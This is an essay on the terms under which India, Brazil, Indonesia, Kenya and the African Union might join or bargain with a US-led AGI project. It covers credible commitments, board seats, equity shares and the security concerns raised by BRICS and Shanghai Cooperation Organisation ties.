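Donors could at least hand over COVAX doses once. Access to AGI would be a service that the founders could stop at any time, and they would promise it before building AGI. At that stage they would want something in return, such as a country's agreement not to train its own large models. Once they had AGI, they would need that country much less and might decide that the promise was too expensive. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly foreigners can lose access.

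In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution gave the poor the vote because the poor had no reason to believe that promised payments would continue after the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could secure the payments for themselves. By the same argument, a seat on the project's board may be the only guarantee of benefits that an outside state can believe.

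The vote worked in Europe because the new voters were numerous enough to win elections. This weakens the comparison with AGI, since India's 1 percent under Forethought's plan could not decide anything, and Kenya would have even less. A government willing to break a treaty on profits would also be willing to ignore a lost vote. It could also withhold shares, much as the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves when the Taliban took power in 2021.

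Recipient countries would gain more from a vote on whether benefits can be cut off than from a small share of the vote on all decisions. If the founders needed the agreement of most other recipients before cutting off a country's benefits, they would find it harder to punish one country over a political dispute, though this rule would not bind a founder that was ready to leave the treaty.

Outsiders would need some physical control over the project's hardware to protect themselves against broken promises. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke its word, or share control of a mechanism that disables the hardware remotely. Hosting data centres could give India or Brazil some leverage, if the founders were willing to build there, but it would also give a hostile future government a way to sabotage the project.

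The founders could make their promises easier to believe by delivering benefits early, for example by training engineers and building a computing centre in Nairobi before the largest training run. They could also put money into an independent fund that they could not reclaim. For Kenya, this would very likely be better than a seat with 0.1 percent of the votes.

Early payment can't cover the largest benefits, however, because nobody can hand over the profits or medicines of a system that does not yet exist. For those benefits, countries outside the project would have to rely on the founders' goodwill, or on the founders still having some reason to fear their anger. India, with its nuclear weapons and engineers, could rely on that fear more safely than Kenya.

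## What Brazil and Indonesia would bring and demand

Brazil and Indonesia fall somewhere between India and Kenya in bargaining power. Neither has nuclear weapons or as many AI engineers as India, so the founders would have little reason to fear them after AGI arrived. But both have things the founders might want before then, such as minerals, electricity and good standing among other developing countries. Nobody has offered either government a seat, so the best guide to their terms is what they have funded, signed and refused in the past few years.

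### Brazil's power, minerals and money

Brazil has about 213 million people and the largest economy in Latin America. It gets nearly nine tenths of its electricity from renewable sources, which appeals to companies that need a lot of power and have promised to cut their emissions. In September 2025 the government introduced Redata, a tax incentive that suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment for operators that used clean energy and kept a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market. The president issued it as a provisional measure, which lapses within months unless Congress turns it into law. Brazil would probably want a similar capacity rule in an AGI project, so that Brazilians could use some of the computers foreigners install there.

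Brazil also has the world's second-largest known reserves of rare earths, after China, though it mines very little. Washington seems to want them. When the Trump administration proposed a 25 percent tariff on Brazilian goods in June 2026, it exempted rare earths and other metals, according to The Financial Express' *Trump administration proposes 25pc tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices*. But in a newspaper article on the eve of the October election, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *What Role Did the U.S. and Donald Trump Play* (2026), President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva listed these minerals with oil and the Amazon among the things patriotic Brazilians were defending. It would be very hard for him to give them up soon afterwards for a fraction of a percent of the project's votes.

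Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028, called "AI for the Good of All", shows how much the government was prepared to spend. *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), a set of slides on the plan, breaks the money down by source:

| Source | R$ billion |
|---|---|
| Loans, mostly from public lenders | 12.72 |
| Grants from the national science fund | 5.57 |
| Federal budget, subject to approval each year | 2.90 |
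| Private companies | 1.06 |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.36 |
| Total | 23.03 |

Brazil's five-year AI plan totals about $4.1 billion at the exchange rate of December 2026, and more than half of it is loans. A board seat on Forethought's terms would cost over $10 billion, more than twice as much. Brazil could raise the money, since its economy produces more than $2 trillion a year. But the finance minister would have to explain why a minority vote in California deserved more money than all the AI projects at home.

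Most of the plan is about using AI. The slides show R$13.79 billion for innovation in companies, and a Brazilian government list of the plan's actions includes R$9.1 billion for AI in the country's industrial policy and R$600 million for keeping talented people in Brazil. Regulation and governance get R$103 million, less than 0.5% of the total, so a Brazilian board member might have almost as much trouble as the Kenyan minister getting independent advice on an unreleased model.

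Brazil's government wants one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, and Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) lists advanced language models in Portuguese, trained on Brazilian data, among the aims, "to strengthen sovereignty in AI". This would not threaten an AGI project. Even at 10^19 calculations a second, which is generous for a machine that Brazil could afford, the supercomputer would need about three years of uninterrupted work to reach 10^27 calculations, the point at which Forethought would require the project's permission. Brazil would give up almost nothing for now by promising to stay below that limit, but it might still object to having to ask permission.

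### The AI bill

Brazil has been writing an AI law since 2023. The bill, PL 2338/2023, would require developers and operators to assess the impact of their systems and set up a supervisory authority. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote pending a deal with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed it until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 5 November the Chamber's committee was still waiting for its lead deputy's opinion.

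This could take much longer, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate. Most of the bill would take effect only 730 days after publication, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, the main rules would start in 2029.

The copyright provisions of Brazil's AI bill matter most to an AGI project. The Senate's text would require developers to publish a summary of the protected content they trained on and pay the rights holders, who could negotiate individually or collectively. It is unsettled whether these requirements would apply to a developer in the United States. Belfield suggested that poorer countries might exchange training data for a share of the gains from AI. Brazil's bill would do something similar, but the money would go to publishers and artists, who are not the poorest Brazilians.

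### The BRICS statement

Brazil spoke most fully about who should govern AI when it chaired BRICS in 2025. On 6 July, in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI for civilian uses. China, Russia and India also signed it, so the wording is a compromise, but the chair has a lot of influence over such texts. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), a report for Brazil's state news agency, described it as a common position for talks with the rich countries that lead in AI.

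The leaders put the United Nations at the centre and said that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". They said every country has a right to develop AI as well as use it, to regulate it at home, and to get access to the technology and its "critical components". They encouraged open-source development and open foundation models. They also wanted protection against exploitative data extraction and "fair remuneration" for the use of copyrighted work.

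A paragraph near the end addresses AGI, which the main UN texts on AI had not singled out. It calls for ethical research and responsible deployment, and expresses hope that AGI will speed up growth in developing countries. It also warns that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new kinds of technological dependence.

The nine founders in Forethought's proposal would very likely count as a few actors, whatever they did with the profits. But the leaders did not say how many actors would be enough or ask to join any project. An advocate of wider membership could fairly argue that admitting India, Brazil and Indonesia, which all endorsed this paragraph, would address it better than paying a dividend. The rest of the statement would be harder to satisfy, because guarding the project's weights would conflict with the call for open models, and limiting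 other countries' training runs would conflict with the right to develop AI.

Lula put the complaint more bluntly. He told the summit that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, an article on Brazil's BRICS website.

### Why Brazil signed with China

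A year later Brazil became a founder of WAICO, which China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. This is awkward for a government that had urged avoiding fragmentation at all costs. Brazil could point out that WAICO's members promise to uphold the UN Charter and that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Still, its commitment to the UN evidently does not stop it from joining other bodies that require little of it.

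Brazil had practical reasons to join. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) describes the decision as part of a deepening exchange with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and cooperation centres with BRICS and the main Latin American grouping. The training places come to fewer than 40 for each G77 member, so the offer was modest, but accepting it required little.

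Brazil signed on 16 July 2026, the day after President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on many of its goods. The tariff almost certainly did not prompt the signature, since governments agree on such texts beforehand. But the United States had been threatening Brazil for a year and had given it no reason to turn China down.

### Tariffs and the October election

The quarrel began in July 2025, when Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazil and cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup. A ruling in February 2026 removed the legal basis for that tariff and the rest of Trump's emergency tariffs. By then the administration had opened a case against Brazil under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. According to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026), the duties it announced in July 2026 were the first major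 ones aimed at a single country since the ruling.

The grounds for the US tariffs matter more here than the rate. The US trade representative's office listed digital trade and electronic payments among its complaints (USTR 2026). The payments complaint is mainly about Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, which Washington considers unfair to American payment companies. The administration also objects to Brazil's regulation of American digital platforms (Exame's *Governo Lula cobra dos EUA documento para destravar negociações sobre tarifaço*, 2026). Brazil's government considers both domestic matters. On 3 December the lower house passed a bill that would let the antitrust authority impose special duties on companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). The bill still needs the Senate's approval. If those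 duties applied to the companies building the AGI, Brazil would be regulating its own partners.

Talks had been stuck since September. Exame reported that American negotiators had promised a proposal after Brazil's election, and that Lula's government believed the negotiators were hoping for a different winner. On 25 November, Washington instead announced that it was considering an extra duty on sugar and a 10 percent tariff on Brazilian aircraft, to "help bring Brazil to the table" (The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026)). Brazil replied that it would not give in to such threats (Exame's *O que os EUA querem do Brasil* (2026)).

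Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 percent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flavio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, had campaigned on closer ties with Trump, according to KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026). He refused to concede and wanted a court to annul the vote. In his victory speech, Lula promised stronger digital regulation and said that Brazil was nobody's backyard.

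A two-point swing in the vote would have given Brazil a president much keener on an American project. The founders could not assume that either attitude would last, and a seat on the board would have to last through elections in both countries. Brazil's Congress must approve treaties, but ratification is less of a worry because the newly elected Congress is conservative and might like an American-led project better than Lula does.

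### What Brazil would accept

Brazil would probably ask for data centres on its territory, payment for Brazilian content, a vote on the AI's values, and the freedom to keep training its own models. It would refuse to give up its regulation of foreign technology companies or promise its minerals to one buyer. Forethought's ban on AI trade would require members to help punish countries that stayed outside the project, which Brazil would be very unlikely to do. Brazil is fighting American tariffs at the World Trade Organization, so it would find it hard to join a trade ban organised from Washington.

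Full membership is therefore implausible while the tariff dispute lasts, and probably until Trump leaves office in January 2029. One member of Lula's government told Exame that the American trade office was more pragmatic than the State Department, which Brazilian diplomats consider ideological and close to the Bolsonaro camp. The State Department also runs Pax Silica, and if it handled invitations to an AGI project, Brazil would be dealing with the less friendly agency. Partial membership is more plausible, and Brazil has accepted it before, at the physics laboratory CERN.

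However, the quarrel would make Brazil's acceptance worth more if it ever came. Argentina's joining an American body mainly shows outsiders that its president admires Trump. If Lula joined after two years of tariffs, governments that distrust Washington, such as South Africa's, would have some reason to think he had won real concessions. Portuguese-speaking countries like Angola and Mozambique might also pay attention, especially if Brazil had made the models work well in their language. Brazil's neighbours would probably care less. Argentina and Chile are already in Pax Silica, and AFP's report in The Standard, *Brazil's Lula clinches poll victory, Bolsonaro seeks to annul election* (2026), lists both among countries that have moved right with Trump's backing.

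### Indonesia's sand, nickel and missing budget

Indonesia has about 285 million people, the largest economy in Southeast Asia and more than half of the world's nickel production. The government also wants to make chips. According to Antara News' *Indonesia targets global semiconductor supply chain role* (2026), the country has 340 million tons of silica sand, the raw material of silicon, but purifying the sand and making something from it is harder than obtaining it. In October the planning ministry was looking across Asia for partners to help build a semiconductor industry (Antara News' *Indonesia seeks Asian partners to build semiconductor ecosystem* (2026)). For data centres, Indonesia can offer the island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, where land and power are scarce. Indonesia's electricity is less attractive than Brazil's because most of it comes from coal.

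Indonesia's nickel policy is the best guide to how it bargains. In 2020 it stopped exporting raw ore, so anyone who wanted the metal had to build smelters in Indonesia. Chinese companies built most of them. The European Union challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won, but Indonesia appealed and kept the ban in place. Indonesian officials are still pursuing the same idea. In October they proposed a partnership with Chile that would include joint industrial projects and cooperation among mineral producers (Shanghai Metals Market's *Indonesia and Chile Propose Green Minerals Partnership* (2026)). Indonesia would very likely treat data and computing power the same way, and ask the project to do some of the work there.

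Indonesia began planning for AI before it began funding it. It adopted a national strategy in 2020 that runs to 2045, and the communications ministry published a draft roadmap for consultation in August 2025. The draft proposed a sovereign AI fund for 2027 to 2029 under Danantara, the state investment agency, but did not specify its size. Danantara holds state companies that the government values at more than $900 billion, so paying $10 billion for a board seat is conceivable. But most of that value is in banks and in oil and power companies that the government can't easily sell.

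Indonesia's AI rules are also less extensive than those in Brazil's bill. Indonesia has had a data protection law since 2022 and non-binding ethical guidance on AI since 2023, and in 2025 the government chose to start with presidential regulations on the roadmap and on AI ethics. The project would face fewer legal obstacles in Indonesia than in Brazil, but an Indonesian board member would have less domestic law to cite when asking the founders for safeguards.

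### Between two reefs

Indonesians call their foreign policy "free and active". Mohammad Hatta, then vice-president, set it out in a 1948 speech about rowing between two reefs, the American and Soviet blocs. The policy has never meant isolation. In January 2025 Indonesia became a full member of BRICS, whose other leaders welcomed it in the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). It has also been in talks to join the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, since 2024.

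Indonesia's OECD candidacy suggests that it will accept intrusive conditions in return for a place it values, because OECD committees examine a candidate's laws field by field and every existing member must agree to admit it. One of those members is Israel, with which Indonesia has long refused diplomatic relations. Israel is also a founder of Pax Silica, but it is not one of the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan for an AGI project, so in this respect that project would be easier for Indonesia to join than Pax Silica.

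Officially, Indonesia does not join military alliances, but Report's *Indonesia considers joining Mecca agreement* (2026) cites three unnamed Turkish officials as saying that Jakarta was considering a pact that Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had signed in August. An Indonesian embassy could not confirm the claim, and experts noted that President Prabowo Subianto had said the country would not join alliances. Indonesians might well call an AGI project an alliance if it also served its members' armed forces.

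### The trade agreement

Unlike Brazil, Indonesia negotiated early over Trump's tariffs, and in February 2026 it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. According to Antara News, Article 3 commits Indonesia not to impose discriminatory digital services taxes on American companies and to make digital trade easier, including by letting data flow across borders. In the July 2025 framework that preceded the agreement, Indonesia had also agreed to lift restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States and to cooperate on export controls.

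These promises would make Indonesia an easier partner than Brazil, because Washington is punishing Brazil partly over its digital trade rules. They also leave Indonesia with less to bargain with, since a government that has already agreed to let data leave the country will struggle to ask an AGI project for something in return. Jakarta made some of these concessions under threat of emergency tariffs that the US Supreme Court struck down the day after Indonesia signed.

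Even so, in early December the Indonesian and US governments were discussing energy and communications technology deals worth over $2 billion (Antara News, *Indonesia, US discuss US$2 billion energy, communications partnership*, 2026).

### A "multisource" strategy

Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, calls the approach "multisource". In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026), he explains that WAICO is about applying AI, while Pax Silica is about the wider industry behind it, and gives Indonesia's work with a British chip company as another example of the approach. China's offer fits, since the cooperation centres Xi promised include one with ASEAN. *Indonesia and China in Defense and Energy Talks*, by Watanabe, Mita and Walker, draws on the Associated Press and reports that Indonesian and Chinese ministers discussed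 AI, satellites and joint military exercises in August.

Indonesia has kept its position on Pax Silica so vague that press reports conflict. In July, The Jakarta Post reported that the country had joined, while Antara News reported the same week that it had not. By September, the Post's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) listed only Singapore and the Philippines as Southeast Asian members.

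This works as long as AI is an ordinary technology that a country can buy from several suppliers. Airlangga described it that way in Shanghai, calling AI "a neutral and non-political tool". Ali Abdullah Wibisono, who teaches international relations at the University of Indonesia, told a panel in September that AI had become an instrument of power. If AGI could design weapons or break codes, Wibisono would be right, and Indonesia would have to choose between joining an American project and cooperating closely with China on the same technology. Its foreign policy is meant to avoid such choices.

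Indonesia is therefore likely to prefer a limited role in a project to a central one. It could buy shares, host a data centre on Batam, send engineers for training and vote on how developers train the AI to treat Islam or Indonesian languages. Even the present American administration could plausibly accept these terms. It is much less likely to offer a seat with secret briefings and obligations towards the other members, and Jakarta might decline one anyway.

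### Leaving WAICO as a condition

The draft letter that Reuters described in August suggests that Washington would first ask Brazil and Indonesia to leave WAICO. If Pax Silica members cannot belong to initiatives with conflicting expectations, members of an AGI project presumably could not either.

Brazil and Indonesia would lose little in practice by leaving, perhaps some training places and a share in a cooperation centre. But Lula won an election on the promise that Brazil was nobody's backyard, and an Indonesian president who left on American orders would be abandoning a policy older than most of his voters. Both governments would very probably refuse unless the project offered them far more than the 0.17 and 0.22 percent of equity that Forethought's formula reserves for them.

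Requiring Brazil and Indonesia to leave WAICO would also cost the founders much of the legitimacy they wanted from admitting them. According to the Jakarta Post, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brunei, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar are in WAICO too. If Indonesia joined the American project and stayed in WAICO, those governments would see that they could deal with Washington without breaking with Beijing, and some might ask for similar terms, whereas if Indonesia had to leave first, they would see a neighbour changing sides. The same goes for Brazil and the African members of WAICO. The members that would bring the most legitimacy are therefore also the ones the founders would find hardest to trust with secrets.

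## African terms for joining

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out what African governments have agreed they want from AI. Ministers approved it in Accra in July 2024, and it runs to 2030. The founders of an AGI project could consult it before making an offer. Brazil and Indonesia, by contrast, would each bargain for themselves.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy promotes the use of AI by farmers, clinics, schools and public offices, and suggests that African companies might find niches in fields such as language processing and chip design. It was not written with an AGI project in mind, so any African terms for joining one have to be inferred from what the Union has asked of governments, companies and donors.

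### The Continental AI Strategy

The strategy has five focus areas: using AI for development, limiting its risks, building capabilities, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and abroad. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, governments were to write national strategies, set up institutions and look for funding. The main projects would begin in 2028, after a review in 2027. If the founders negotiated a treaty in 2027, most African governments would have planned computing centres but built few of them.

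On governance, the Union wants its members to enforce existing laws on matters like data protection and competition, find gaps in those laws, and create independent bodies to oversee AI. It also wants two continental boards, one to advise governments and an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. An AGI project would fit that description. The strategy also asks the African Union Commission, the Union's executive, to lead Africa's part in global debates on AI, including those on existential risk.

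The main complaint about data is that a few companies hold most of the data on Africans, while African researchers often cannot access data held by their own governments. The Union wants shared pools of data for African developers and common rules for sending data across borders. By its count, Africa had 1.8 percent of the world's large data centres in 2023, enough to meet about a tenth of local demand.

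The Union also considers the dominance of English-language models a threat to African cultures. *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, cites a 2025 study in which the major language models supported only 42 of about 2,000 African languages, and only four consistently: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy.

The African Union wants African governments and companies to provide most of the money for its AI strategy, because it thinks AI built on foreign money would not be sovereign. The strategy has no budget. Foreign partners would contribute funds, expertise and data such as satellite images, and the Union planned to use its G20 seat to find more partners.

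### Sixty billion dollars on paper

Governments have so far carried out mostly the parts of the strategy that require drafting documents. When the Union adopted it, six African countries had a stand-alone AI strategy. Kenya, Ghana and Zimbabwe are among those that have since produced one, though none of the bodies in Zimbabwe's plan was operating by May 2026, according to iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026). South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April after AI-generated references turned up in it. Governments have made more progress on data protection. Thirty-nine African countries now have a working data protection authority, up from fewer than ten in 2015.

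The Union also shares its role in AI policy with Smart Africa, a separate alliance whose board includes 42 heads of state. In November 2025 that board set up a fifteen-member Africa AI Council, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven of the members are ministers, including Kenya's, and the others include executives from Microsoft, Google and Orange. The council can make recommendations but cannot set rules.

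At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, more than fifty governments endorsed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund drawn from public, private and philanthropic sources. Nine months later, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), there was still no formula for who would pay and no timetable for raising the money. More than twenty African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and some of the governments that had promised billions were cutting health and education. In late July 2026 the fund had "yet to take off", according to Munga's *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026). Neither account mentions any contributions, so the fund has probably raised little or nothing.

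Other schemes are smaller. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) want to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). They launched the initiative in Nairobi in February, and in October UNDP (2026) still described a mission to move it from launch to delivery. In November the Bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

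The United Arab Emirates has been quicker. It announced $1 billion for African AI projects in November 2025, and a year later an official said that more than a tenth of it was being deployed (Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026)). The office behind the scheme finances Emirati exporters, partly by lending to governments that buy from them. The money is useful, but it buys Emirati goods and leaves little room for the sovereignty the Union had in mind.

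African governments could not buy a $10 billion board seat with their joint AI fund. However, if the project's founders paid up front for computing centres and training, they would offer something that Africa's own institutions have promised but not yet delivered.

### Five terms and what they would cost

Five terms for joining follow fairly naturally from the strategy and the Kigali declaration.

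| Term | What the founders would have to do | Strain on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pay for African engineers, regulators and model testers | Very little |
| Local computing | Build centres that Africans can use for their own work | Little, unless the centres hold the project's best model |
| Control of data | Use African records only under African law, and pay for them | Moderate |
| Shared ownership | Let African governments hold equity together | Little at the reserved share, a great deal beyond it |
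| A voice for the Union | Accept a representative whom the Union chooses | Considerable |

Staff training is the easiest term to meet. The Lawyers Hub in Nairobi and France's development agency have proposed a fund of $200 million over five years to strengthen African AI regulation, according to iAfrica. That is 0.02 percent of the cost of the $1 trillion training run that Forethought describes, and it would pay for the kind of staff the Kenyan minister lacks.

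A computing centre would also be cheap beside that sum, though electricity might be harder to secure. Munga cites a World Bank estimate that only 53 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have access to electricity. Security is the greater difficulty, because running a model in Nairobi means keeping a copy of its weights there, and the founders would be reluctant to send their best model to a site they did not guard. They would more likely supply chips to African developers and serve the most capable model from abroad, which is the kind of dependence the South Centre warned about in Geneva.

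The data term would matter most for records that the founders cannot collect from the internet, such as those of hospitals and farms. In December 2025, Kenya signed a five-year health agreement under which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion. About a week later, a Kenyan court suspended the parts on sharing health data after a consumer group argued that they put patients' privacy at risk. An AGI project that promised a cheap AI doctor would seek much the same records.

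The founders would give up less than it might seem by granting African countries ownership, because Forethought's plan already reserves equity for countries in good standing. If all 54 African countries qualified, they would together hold about 2.5 percent. If the eight founders other than the United States split their 15 percent equally, each would hold less than that.

That share could matter in a vote. If every share carried a vote, the United States and seven of the other founders would hold 65.1 percent, just short of the two thirds they need for a major decision. African governments voting together could supply the rest, which neither Kenya with 0.07 percent nor India with 1 percent could do. African governments could not close the gap if two founders refused, or if the reserved shares turned out to carry no votes. Letting them pool their shares and appoint one board member would take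 nothing more from the founders than the plan already gives away. The founders would only have to waive the minimum investment for a board seat.

Two other African demands would be harder to meet. The founders would almost certainly refuse to let the Union's proposed ethics board approve their training runs, although they could let it review how the models are used in Africa. The Kigali declaration committed governments to an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The founders could tolerate this policy, but a government with cheap access to AGI would have little reason to buy from a start-up in Lagos, and the start-ups might object to joining the project.

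### The Union's weak mandate

The African Union has little power to bind its members on technology. Its Continental AI Strategy gives member governments the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy, and a government that doesn't do so faces no penalty. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori of the Future of Privacy Forum expect the strategy to serve as a "guiding light" for national rules.

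Treaties take a long time to enter into force. African leaders adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo in 2014, but it did not take effect until 2023, even though it needed only fifteen ratifications. It binds only the countries that ratified it.

So the Union could not promise the founders that no African country would train a model above 10^27 calculations, or that all of them would protect the project's technology. The founders would need each government's signature for those commitments. But a Union representative could argue and vote for African governments without being able to make them obey. These governments have some practice at being represented this way, through the Union's G20 seat and the common position on the Security Council that they have held since 2005. Although the Union could not commit any government, giving it a vote would get the founders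 African consent to a decision, and they could negotiate obligations country by country.

### Kenya as the test case

If the founders preferred a single African state, Kenya would be an obvious candidate. It is one of four countries that together received over 83 percent of Africa's AI start-up funding in early 2025, according to News Ghana. Its national AI strategy, launched that March, runs to 2030. The strategy focuses on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, and emphasizes keeping control of Kenyan data. A proposed AI Bill would create an AI commissioner and sort systems by risk, roughly as the EU does. The Lawyers Hub report warned that the bill's credibility would depend on whether the commissioner was properly funded from the first day.

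Kenya has also done some of the work that a board member would need to understand. It was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, though it had no institute on the scale of the British or American ones. In 2025 Kenya joined other members in testing how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Swahili. This was a real contribution, but the tests covered released models, and a minister would not have learned much from them about an unreleased AGI.

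At the UN, Kenya has called for developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers" of AI regulation (The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*). It also has close ties to the United States, which in 2024 made it the first major non-NATO ally in Sub-Saharan Africa. That year, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre. They hoped to eventually expand the data centre to a gigawatt, about two fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand.

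China lent Kenya most of the money for its new railway. President William Ruto upgraded relations with Beijing in April 2025, and that autumn Kenya converted its dollar railway loans into yuan to save on interest. Kenya is very probably a founding signatory of WAICO. In the summer of 2025 the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee called for a review of Kenya's status as an ally, partly because of its ties to China. If Washington objects to a country it has just honoured, it would probably object to most other African candidates too.

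### Whom would Kenya speak for?

The dispute over data workers is a reason to doubt that Kenya's government would speak for all Kenyans. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Nairobi had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Content moderators who had worked for Meta's contractors sued Meta, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that they could do so in Kenya. That year the Senate's majority leader introduced a bill that would shield foreign clients from claims by outsourced workers.

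The government understandably wanted the jobs and feared that the clients would move to another country. A Kenyan minister on the board would face the same temptation. If the project hired thousands of Kenyans to check its models' answers, she might hesitate to press for better pay, and she would have even less of a duty to workers in Uganda or the Philippines.

Her country's interests also differ from those of its neighbours. Swahili is one of the four African languages that models already cover consistently, so Kenya has less reason than most to push for coverage of the others, although many Kenyans speak other languages at home. Sudan banned imports from Kenya in March 2025, after a paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army gathered allies in Nairobi to plan a rival government. The previous month, African governments chose Mahmoud Ali Youssouf of Djibouti to head the African Union Commission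 over Kenya's candidate, the former prime minister Raila Odinga. Kenya's neighbours have not authorised it to speak for them, though none of this makes it unusually unpopular.

If the founders chose Kenya themselves, it would therefore probably be a token member, useful for publicity and occasionally in argument. It would add more legitimacy as the Union's nominee, required to follow other governments' instructions and report back to them, and more still if it voted their pooled 2.5 percent rather than its own 0.07 percent. Kenya would then have to vote against the founders when most African governments wanted it to, perhaps even against its own interest in outsourcing work. Ruto faces an election in August 2027, so the founders would also need to know whether any successor would accept those instructions.

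## The security cost of members with BRICS and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation ties

Kenya belongs to neither BRICS nor the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that Russia, China and four Central Asian states founded in 2001, so its board representative would have no duties to Russia or China under either. Brazil and Indonesia are in BRICS, and India is in both. These memberships are a poor guide to who would leak, though an American official deciding which of the four countries could see an unreleased model would probably start with them.

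### What the two groups require

BRICS requires almost nothing of its members, who have no duty to defend one another or share intelligence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the BRICS Group and Why Is It Expanding?*, it is an informal group without a charter, a secretariat or common funds, and its leaders decide by consensus. SAIIA (2025), a South African think tank, counted ten full members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. Saudi Arabia had neither accepted nor declined its invitation. Two members, Iran and the Emirates, have fought each other, according to the investment firm Franklin Templeton.

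The SCO demands more of its members than BRICS does. Its ten members are China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus. The *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2002) contains no promise of mutual defence. It commits members not to direct the organisation against other states, and it leaves their obligations under other treaties untouched. Decisions need consensus, and members can stay out of joint projects they dislike. After military strikes on Iran, the other members issued a declaration condemning them and calling for diplomacy. India endorsed the declaration in September 2026, though The Wire noted that, unlike the previous year's, it did not name the United States or Israel.

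The SCO has a counter-terrorism office in Tashkent, which members set up through the *Agreement Between the Member States of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Member governments send their own officials to work there. The office keeps a database on terrorist, separatist and extremist groups and answers requests from members' agencies. *The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and Central Asia's Security Challenges*, a book from the Geneva centre DCAF, lists a 2004 agreement on protecting the office's classified information. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2022) says India had to accept 34 SCO agreements to join, and three more that took effect later. Indian officials therefore meet Russian and Chinese ones regularly, but the office's work gives India no reason to tell them about an American AI model.

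The SCO's 2007 treaty on "good neighbourliness" could cause more trouble. According to a Chinese news report summarised in Chinascope's *Beijing Approves SCO's Long Term Friendly Cooperation Treaty* (2008), signatories should not join alliances or groups hostile to other signatories. India and Pakistan joined the treaty in March 2017 (SCO, 2017). If India entered an American AGI project, China could call the project hostile and accuse India of breaking the treaty. That would embarrass India but probably not stop it from joining. India and Pakistan both stayed in the SCO after firing missiles at each other in May 2025, and India already meets the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, which China dislikes.

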